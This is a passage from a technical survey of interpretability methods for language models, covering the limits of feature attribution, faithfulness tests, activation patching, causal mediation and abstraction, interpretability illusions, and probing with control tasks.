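The theorem covers three tasks. The first is telling whether the output responds to small changes in a feature. The second is algorithmic recourse, which here means telling whether someone should raise or lower a feature, such as a credit score, to get a better result. The third is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that affects a diagnosis.

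Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, and a baseline distribution with mean 0, they calculated that the sign of the score contradicts the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at recourse and at finding spurious features in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data. No method did well on the images, where each feature was a single pixel. The networks were small and none processed language, so the result may not apply to a language model's response to whole words.

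### Running the model again

One more evaluation of *f* and *g* above, at *x* = 1.1, is enough to show that the output of *f* rises to 1.1 while that of *g* falls to 0.88. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude more generally that a user who has defined the task can often just test the model on it.

They give a guarantee for spurious features. Assume that the output never changes by more than *L* per unit of the feature. The user runs the model at *n* random values within a distance δ of the original and calls the model sensitive if the output moves at any of them. She never raises a false alarm, and she detects a change of size ε with probability

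1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the inner bracket is 0.6, so five runs detect the change with 92% probability. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten watermark pixels under the same conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting the change more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. Direct evaluation is therefore practical for a few specific questions but not for exploring a long document.

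The theorems still allow several uses of attribution. A complete method divides the difference between the output and the baseline output among the input features. If the model is linear, the scores also describe its behaviour on other inputs. For small enough changes, the plain gradient is reliable where complete and linear methods are not. The proof doesn't cover the conditional version of Shapley values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result.

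It also doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or replaced by a filler, because such a feature has only two values. But a Shapley value can still mislead about the effect of replacing a word. In the film review, "dull" had a Shapley value of −0.15, while replacing it lowered *m* by 2.0, which a single extra run would have revealed.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Later papers sometimes misstate this result. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

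### Randomising the weights and retraining the network

Researchers had been testing attribution methods empirically for years before these theorems. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two checks. In the first, the experimenter replaces the trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the saliency map. If the map barely changes, it cannot explain what the network learned. In the second, the experimenter trains a network on the same data with shuffled labels and compares its maps with the original network's.

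In Sarpong and Commey's summary of the evidence, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients pass both checks. Guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, fails both. Its maps may look sharp, but an edge detector could produce a sharp map without using the trained weights. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because even meaningless scores would pass if they depended on the weights. The outcome also depends on the software, the architecture and the dataset, so Sarpong and Commey keep it separate from their table of axioms.

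Hooker and colleagues objected that the erasure test, which deletes the top-scoring features, produces images unlike the training data. The prediction may then change because the image is strange and not because the deleted pixels mattered. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), masks the top-scoring share of the features in every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the masked images, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random masking. If the attribution is good, masking the features it scores highest should reduce accuracy more than random masking does.

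Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs, but the test then evaluates a new network instead of the original. Suppose a dataset contains two identical features and the original network uses only one of them. A correct attribution gives that feature all the credit. If that feature is removed, the new network can learn from the duplicate and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution fails the test. ROAR measures whether the selected features hold information that the rest of the data lacks, and these may not be the features the original network used.

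### Perturbation scores for language models

Retraining a large language model for every test is impractical, so researchers still perturb its input. Two common measures are comprehensiveness, the change in the output when the top-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency, how well the output is preserved when only those words remain. "Soft" versions avoid a fixed cut-off by keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The other words are replaced with vectors of zeros.

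Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this design favors methods that give high scores to everything, because they keep more words and an output computed from more words is usually closer to the original. They tested the soft measures on film reviews from the IMDb dataset with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089. The random scores beat six of the seven real methods and lost only to Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

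To correct for this, they raise all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results. Over five datasets and two models, random scores then came last for sufficiency on both models. They averaged 0.427 on one model, compared with 0.459 to 0.505 for the real methods, and 0.365 on the other, compared with 0.419 to 0.467. Much of the apparent success of random scores had come from the number of words kept.

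Attribution methods do not do very well in the corrected results either. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. On sufficiency, most methods had an advantage only when at least half the words remained. Huang and Chan cannot say whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. The test still uses zeroed vectors, so Hooker's objection still applies. Older rankings of attribution methods by soft perturbation scores are unreliable unless the tests controlled how much text each method kept.

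### Rankings under correlated features

Some claims rank features across a whole dataset, such as "income is the main driver of this lender's decisions". Caraker and colleagues argue that when features are correlated, no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A faithful ranking matches the order of importance in each trained model, a stable one stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order.

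Caraker and colleagues' proof assumes what they call the Rashomon property, meaning that for two correlated features, one trained model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so it contradicts one of them. The argument is valid, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, since one ranking cannot match two models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues have checked their proofs by computer, which confirms the deductions but not that real models meet the assumptions.

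If two features play exactly the same role in the data, swapping them in a model gives another model that performs equally well, with the importances swapped. Caraker and colleagues claim that ordinary training makes such disagreement between models inevitable, but they admit that one step of their argument is informal. Their numerical predictions are also rough. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, their basic formula for boosted decision trees predicts that the dominant feature will be 5.26 times as important as the other, but the measured ratios ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees. The most useful evidence of how often models disagree is their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% of which had unstable feature rankings.

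One solution is to average the feature importances over 25 or more retrained models and report a tie where the order is unstable. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not what any one model does. This instability has little bearing on a study of one output from a fixed language model, because the study involves no retraining, but it limits claims that models trained in a certain way rely on one feature more than another.

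### The evidence an attribution claim needs

All the tests above change something and check whether the scores predicted the effect. We can therefore define faithfulness relative to a declared set of changes. Sarpong and Commey describe one such definition, the infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues. For a random perturbation *I*, subtracted from the input, it compares the change that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

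infidelity = 𝔼[(Σⱼ *I*ⱼφⱼ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²].

The distribution of *I* plays the same part as *μ*, the distribution over queries in the framework of Méloux and colleagues.

The most faithful scores depend on this distribution. With the function *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 1), for example, setting either or both features to 0 lowers the output by 1. If the declared changes remove one feature at a time, the scores (1, 1) predict every result and have an infidelity of 0, while (½, ½) has an infidelity of ¼. If the only declared change removes both features, (½, ½) has an infidelity of 0 and (1, 1) has an infidelity of 1. If all three changes are equally likely, (⅔, ⅔) does better than either, with an infidelity of ⅑, but no pair of scores predicts all three results. The remaining error comes from the interaction between the features, which separate scores cannot represent.

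Researchers who make an attribution claim should therefore say which changes it is meant to predict. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist built around the choices that determine what a score means: the treatment of absent features, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of perturbations, and any rule for passing credit back through the layers. Not every method involves all of these choices. For language models, researchers should also report which output they are explaining and how they combined scores across vectors and tokens.

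The claim then needs a test on input changes that the method did not use to compute the scores. The test should include random scores as a comparison and retain the same amount of text for each method. Repeating the analysis with a second plausible baseline is also worthwhile. If the ranking of the words reverses, the claim holds only for comparison with one baseline and should be worded that way. A weight-randomisation check takes little effort and can show that a method ignores what the network learned.

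Direct evidence for a specific claim is better than any general faithfulness score. If the researcher says the verdict on "The plot was not dull" depends on "not", she can replace the word with several fillers and report how far *m* falls each time. To claim that the network handles negation this way in general, she needs a sample of negated reviews, including some where the criticism is milder or the negation comes later. Even if the results were consistent, she would not know from them which components carry the effect, or what would happen if she steered the activations directly.

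## Intervening on the model's internal states

To find the components that carry the effect of "not", a researcher has to change the network's internal states and observe the output. She can then claim that setting a particular state to a particular value changes a behaviour by a measured amount on a particular kind of input. Saying only that an attention head "matters for negation" omits the replacement value, the behaviour metric and the inputs, and the result can depend on all three.

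### One patch, step by step

Activation patching starts from two inputs that differ in the property of interest and in little else. Take "The acting was never dull. Verdict:" as the clean input and "The acting was often dull. Verdict:" as the corrupted one. The experiment on the film-review transformer then has five steps:

1. Run the network on the clean input, save its activations and record *m*.
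2. Run it on the corrupted input and record *m* again.
3. Choose a site, such as the output of one attention head at the position of "dull".
4. Repeat the corrupted run with the saved clean activation at that site, and let the later layers compute their results from it.
5. Compare the new *m* with the first two values.

Researchers usually express the result as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

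recovery = (*m*(patched) − *m*(corrupted)) / (*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted)).

Suppose *m* is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change *m*, and 1 means it restored the clean result. Values outside this range can occur. If *m* is nearly the same in the clean and corrupted runs, the denominator is close to zero and a trivial change produces a very large recovery. It is therefore safer to divide the average change over many pairs by the average gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

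The corrupted input determines which states activation patching can identify. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the states that carry information about the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian version of the prompt locates the states that carry information about the language, and may not affect recall of the city. Patching can't detect a component that behaves identically on both inputs, however much the model relies on it.

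### Restoring a state and damaging it

The five steps above describe denoising, which restores a clean state in a corrupted run to test whether that state is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Noising puts a corrupted state into a clean run to test whether the clean state is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Suppose components A and B both feed a third component, C, which alone affects the output. The corrupted input disrupts A and B together.

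| How C combines its inputs | Restoring A or B alone | Damaging A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs only one of them | Behaviour returns | No effect |

Restoring or damaging C changes the output in every case, but a researcher who tests components one at a time, and only restores or only damages them, can miss the other two. For example, if a head that copies "never" and a neuron that detects "dull" have to work together, restoring either one alone will make it seem irrelevant.

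Sufficiency also doesn't show that C itself handled the negation. In the clean run, C receives the results of every earlier component, so its saved activation includes what they computed. For example, restoring the final activation always gives a recovery of 1, wherever the network handled the negation.

Ablation needs no paired input. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation, a form of noising, replaces it with its value on another input. Zero has no special meaning inside most networks. If a head adds roughly the same vector to every review, zeroing its output removes a constant that later layers rely on, causing damage unrelated to the particular review. Mean ablation keeps the constant but can produce a value that never occurs, such as a mean near 0 for a head that outputs +1 for praise and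 −1 for criticism. Resample ablation uses values that do occur, but they vary, so the researcher has to average the results over many samples. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between paired prompts in most situations, because it changes one property while controlling for others and tends to keep activations closer to normal.

### Gender bias as a mediated effect

Patching is closely related to causal mediation analysis, a method used in medical statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects their health. The analysis separates the drug's direct effect on health from its indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as mediators.

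They gave the models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured bias by the ratio *y* = *p*("he") / *p*("she"). The intervention changes "nurse" to "man". Let *z* be the state of the mediator. The three effects on one prompt are:

total effect = *y*(man) / *y*(nurse) − 1,

direct effect = *y*(man, with *z* from the nurse run) / *y*(nurse) − 1,

indirect effect = *y*(nurse, with *z* from the man run) / *y*(nurse) − 1.

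In one worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "nurse", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1, so the total effect, which is the relative change in the ratio, is about 92.6. Measuring the indirect effect requires patching internal states from one run into the other.

Vig and colleagues averaged such effects over 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, the average total effect was 112.3, compared with 0.12 for the same architecture with random weights, so the effect came from training. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the result of patching all of them. But when the researchers patched neurons separately and added up the indirect effects, the sum was only 4.0, so testing one neuron at a time would have missed nearly all of the joint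 effect.

On sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, intervening on ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. Across the GPT-2 models, the effects of intervening on each head separately added up to within about 11% of the effect of intervening on all heads at once.

These numbers are large partly because of the metric. A ratio grows very large when the starting probability of "he" is tiny, and GPT-2 small's average effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions but 15 for stereotypically male ones. Vig and colleagues repeated the analysis with other metrics and found similar patterns. Replacing "nurse" with "man" also removes the profession, so some of the patched neurons may carry information about occupations.

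### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

Mediation analysis can show that a state carries an effect. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing a more detailed hypothesis, that the network implements a particular simpler algorithm. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same results as matching interventions on the network's activations.

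Suppose the proposed algorithm has two yes-or-no variables: whether the adjective is favourable and whether the review negates it. The verdict is positive if exactly one of them is true. The researcher also needs an alignment, which specifies which part of the activation holds each variable. She might propose that one direction at the final position after the first layer holds the negation variable.

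An interchange intervention tests both proposals together. For example, the base input is "The plot was dull" and the source input is "The acting was not good", both of which are negative. If the researcher copies the negation variable from the source into the base, the algorithm negates "dull" and outputs "positive". She then copies the aligned part of the network's activation in the same way and checks whether the network also outputs "positive". The test is demanding because neither original run gives that answer.

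The part to copy need not consist of individual neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, learns a rotation *R* of the activation space by gradient descent, so that the first *k* rotated coordinates play the role of the variable. For a base activation *b* and a source activation *s*, the network receives

*z*′ = *R*⁻¹(first *k* coordinates of *Rs*, remaining coordinates of *Rb*).

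An interchange-intervention accuracy (the share of correct predictions) of 0.9 needs to be compared with a baseline. If half the swaps leave the algorithm's verdict unchanged, an alignment to a direction with no effect on the output would still score 0.5 on a network that classifies reviews correctly. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for swaps that are supposed to change the verdict.

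### How much the settings matter

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tests whether the conclusions of patching experiments hold when the settings change. It compares two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

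Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall with 145 pairs of prompts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues, which used noise, had located factual recall in the early and middle MLPs, the sub-networks of neurons in each layer. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was hardly visible when they replaced words instead. Across several versions of the experiment, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. Patching several neighbouring layers at once also exaggerated the peak. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

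Zhang and Nanda then turned to sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy a name to the output. On 500 clean prompts, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention weight on the correct name. Replacing words preserved this pattern but swapped the names' roles, while adding noise split the weight between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that control the name movers recovered the whole score difference after word replacement (1.04 on the recovery scale), but only 0.49 after noise. This suggests that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. They call their evidence tentative and do not conclude that results obtained with noise are false.

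The choice of metric also affects which heads patching detects. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name. After word replacement, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the threshold for negative effects at −0.027. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022 and was missed. Measuring the difference between the two names' scores instead detected both heads.

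Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word replacement and score differences where possible. Their experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters and tested only the restoring direction. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when the score difference is used, a patch that damages the model can look like a partial repair. In the example with *m* = 4 and *m* = −2, a patch that made both verdicts equally likely would bring *m* to 0, for a recovery of 0.33. Checking the scores of "positive" and "negative" separately would reveal the damage.

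### Networks that compensate for an ablation

Ablation results are hard to interpret if the rest of the network changes its behavior in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's direct and total effects using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with all other components held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when the researchers ablate the layer and let later layers recompute.

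In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information. But when they ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its own contribution. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the loss in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

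Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the score of "positive". With 70% compensation, ablating it lowers the score by only 0.6, so a researcher who ranks layers by ablation would underestimate its contribution. Wang and colleagues had earlier found similar backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, had produced them. Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would make robustness useful, but they did not test this.

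A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant in a normal run, because other components may increase their contribution when it is removed. Researchers can also measure the component's direct effect, or ablate it together with the components that compensate for it. Compensation is usually incomplete, so ablating a component with a strong role should still have a visible effect.

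### Whether finding a fact shows where to edit it

A localisation result might seem to show the best place to change the model's behaviour. Meng and colleagues chose early and middle MLPs for their editing method, ROME, partly because patching had identified them. ROME makes a small change to one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer, such as a false location for a university.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether localizing a fact to a layer predicts how well editing that layer changes the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. For each fact and layer, they added noise to the subject's name, restored the layer's clean activations and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited the layer to make the model give a false answer, and measured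 the increase in that answer's probability as a fraction of the possible increase.

At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between recovery from patching and editing success was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain within most layers. But the result also held for other measures of success and for other editing methods, whose outcomes varied more. Across five kinds of editing problem and four methods, patching results explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance. The relationship was strongest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, which closely matches the patching experiment. Even then, using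 a layer that worked well on average was better than choosing a layer for each fact from its patching result.

Hase and colleagues conclude that patching and editing test different things. Patching locates the information during a normal run, while an edit may override it from elsewhere. Their results undermine the common practice of editing a component to confirm that it holds a fact, because editing a component that never held the fact may also change the answer.

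### The dispute over patching a direction

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component, because several kinds of information can share the same neurons. For a unit vector *v*, the patched activation is

*b*′ = *b* + (*v*·*s* − *v*·*b*) *v*,

where *b* is the original activation and *s* the source. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can change the output as if it had changed the intended property, even when the network normally makes no use of *v*.

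Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first is 4 for favourable reviews and −4 for unfavourable ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every review, but raising it would push the model's verdict towards "positive". Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Suppose we then patch from a favourable review, (4, 0), into an unfavourable one, (−4, 0), along the diagonal *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The projections onto *v* differ by 8/√2, so the patch adds (4, 4) and produces (0, 4). The second coordinate is now 4, a value it never takes in normal runs, and the verdict turns positive. Replacing the whole activation would have no effect, because the second coordinate would remain 0.

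The mixture correlates with sentiment through the disconnected direction and changes the output through the dormant one. DAS searches for directions that change the output in the intended way, so it can find such a mixture. MLPs have many disconnected directions. If 256 neurons feed a vector of 64 numbers, at least 192 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on that vector. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier analysis had found that the MLP played a negligible role in the task. They also found cases in factual recall, and showed that patching a direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style edit. An edit could thus create a pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which might explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

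Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to this definition of an illusion. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under it, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, but they credit the examples with advancing the field.

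The objection to the definition is easier to see in a second small network, where two neurons both carry the sentiment *t*, so the activation is (*t*, *t*). The output adds the first neuron and subtracts the second, so their contributions cancel on every input. Patching the first neuron alone changes the output, and it seems reasonable to say that this neuron carries sentiment to the output. But its direction (1, 0) is an equal mixture of (1, 1), which the output ignores, and (1, −1), along which the activation never varies, so by the definition it is an illusion. The geometry is the same as in the first example, but rotated.

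Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their cases could be described as two real pathways that cancel. They find this implausible as a general account because, by their argument, every MLP between two communicating components would probably contain such a pair. The calculation is the same under both descriptions, so it can't show which is right. Either way, the researcher can say that pushing the activation along *v* changes the verdict, but she needs more evidence to say that the network normally uses *v* to produce it.

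One check is to patch the whole component. Another is to split *v* into the part that affects later layers and the part that does not, and patch each alone. If the effect disappears in both cases, the direction may be of the disputed kind. Makelov and colleagues also describe a successful case, a direction for name position in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds its output to. They supported it with further experiments on the mechanism and consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

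### Alignments flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS restricts the alignment to a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) removes the restriction by replacing the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function φ. The intervention applies φ to both activations, swaps the chosen coordinates and applies φ⁻¹. The paper shows that almost any network can match any algorithm if φ is flexible enough.

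A simplified version of the argument uses φ as a lookup table. Suppose the network gives every possible review a different activation. Then φ can map each activation to the algorithm's variables for that review, stored in separate coordinates, even if the network never computed them. After a swap, φ⁻¹ receives a new combination of values and can convert it into any activation that makes the later layers output the verdict the algorithm requires. The match with the algorithm then comes mostly from φ, since the network supplies little more than a way to tell reviews apart.

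This construction works only if the layer has not merged inputs that the algorithm distinguishes and each possible verdict has some activation that leads to it. For an exact match, the unmodified network must also agree with the algorithm, because swapping a value for itself changes nothing. In practice, a trained φ can get around this last condition by giving each review slightly different coordinates, so that almost every swap produces a new activation.

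Sutter and colleagues fitted linear maps and increasingly complex non-linear maps to networks at different stages of training. The most complex maps reached near-perfect interchange-intervention accuracy on all the networks, including random ones that could not do the task. Simpler non-linear maps, with one or two layers, reached that accuracy as training advanced. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained network, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the network's performance on the task.

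High accuracy therefore means little without a limit on φ, and causal abstraction does not supply one. Requiring linearity solves the problem only if networks represent the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of alignment as part of the question of what it means to implement a computation. It cites small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but reports no known example of a causal variable represented non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. The lack of known examples is a practical reason to start with linear maps, although researchers who search mainly with linear tools would be less likely to find one.

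*Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which even linear maps can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable in the hypothesis. Using a map more flexible than a rotation, one experiment found a pathway by which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations alone failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that required more flexibility. The paper still recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check whether the pathway is parasitic.

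Sutter and colleagues suggest giving more weight to generalisation. A map that captures a variable the network uses should work on new reviews, but there is no reason to expect this of a lookup table fitted to one set of reviews. It is also useful to fit the same map to a network with random weights. If it scores 0.97 there and 0.98 on the trained network, the result comes mostly from the map.

### Activations outside their normal range

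An intervention can put the network into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text, as a baseline of zeros can in feature attribution. The subspace illusion is one example of this problem. Suppose two coordinates of an activation always move together, with values (1, 1) for praise and (−1, −1) for criticism. Patching only the first coordinate from praise into criticism gives (1, −1), a combination that the later layers have never received.

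In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) found that a wide range of methods, including patching and DAS, push a model's internal states away from those it normally produces. They note that some experiments multiply the value of an internal feature by up to 15. A departure can be harmless, for example if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but it is more serious if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. They reduce departures by adding a penalty when training the alignment. On synthetic tasks, a version of this method improved results on inputs unlike the training data.

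*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that the penalty reduces departures in general without targeting the harmful ones. The paper builds cases where the harmful interventions are known and uses them to score detectors. It also cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. Large patches may therefore be harder to interpret even when both activations are natural.

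Some software already tests for this. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing models that score the quality of answers, fits a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to each component's natural activations. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation *a*,

*D* = √((*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ)),

and flags distances above 2. If the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original score difference, the software labels the departure as pernicious, and otherwise as harmless.

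These defaults are crude. For a Gaussian distribution in 64 dimensions, the typical distance from the mean is about 8, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every natural activation. A threshold based on the distances of held-out natural activations would work better. Effect size is also a poor guide, because patching a component the network really uses should have a large effect too.

### The evidence an intervention claim needs

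To support the claim that a first-layer head carries negation to the verdict, the researcher should fix the site, the replacement values, the metric and the range of reviews before the final test, and run that test on reviews that weren't used to find the head. Patching in both directions shows whether the head's output restores the verdict and whether the verdict depends on it. Repeating the test with a second kind of corrupted review shows whether the result depends on one choice of words.

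She also needs patches that should have no effect. Copying the head's output from one negated review to another should leave *m* roughly unchanged, even if the films and adjectives differ. If *m* changes a lot, either the head carries something besides negation or the patch itself disrupts the model. She can measure that disruption by applying patches of the same size in random directions.

If the claim is about a direction, she should add the patch of the whole component and the two partial patches described above. If it is about an algorithm, she should report the accuracy on swaps that change the verdict, the class of alignments she searched, and the score the same search gets on a network with random weights. In both cases, she should compare the patched activations with natural ones. If an ablation has little effect, she should also check whether later components compensated for it.

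A claim that passes could read, with invented figures: "On unseen English reviews with one negated adjective, replacing this head's output with its output on the matching review without negation lowers *m* by 2.4 on average, 60% of the difference in *m* between the two reviews." The claim includes nothing about what the head "understands", and another researcher could repeat the experiment and find that the number is wrong.

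## Measuring the geometry of representations

A geometric claim states that activations contain some information in a particular form, such as a direction, a cluster or a circle. For example, the claim "after the first layer, a plane separates the activations of favourable reviews from those of unfavourable ones" is false if no such plane exists, but it can be true even if later layers don't use the separation. Patching an attention head can show that its output affects the verdict, but not how that output stores the information involved.

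### Probes and the shortcuts open to them

Training a probe leaves the network's own weights fixed. For an activation *h*, a linear probe computes

*p*(label | *h*) = softmax(*Ah* + *b*),

where *A* and *b* are learned. A probe with one hidden layer computes softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)), where *g* sets negative numbers to zero.

What a probing result shows depends on the type of probe. A linear probe succeeds only if flat boundaries separate the labels. A large enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of inputs that the activations distinguish, so its success shows little about how the activations are arranged. The result also depends on the held-out data. If the test reviews contain the same adjectives as the training reviews, the probe may succeed because it has memorised that "dull" usually goes with an unfavourable label. Testing on reviews with new adjectives rules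 out this explanation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. Their linguistic task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Their control task gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the linguistic task minus accuracy on the control task.

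On activations from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, the usual way of regularizing such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

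Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a control task tests only the probe. Its own probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The activations encode which word they belong to, and a random tag is a function of the word, so a high control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

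High selectivity only makes one alternative explanation less likely, that the probe has memorised words. A probe trained to identify favourable reviews could be highly selective but detect enthusiasm instead, if every favourable review in the dataset is enthusiastic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, therefore claims too much when it takes high selectivity to show that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

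A probe's control should target the shortcut the probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of reasoning will let a model recover the answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. This area is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

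For numerical properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values and reports 1 − (probe error / control error). This score is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better on the real values than on the shuffled ones.

### Comparing two sets of activations

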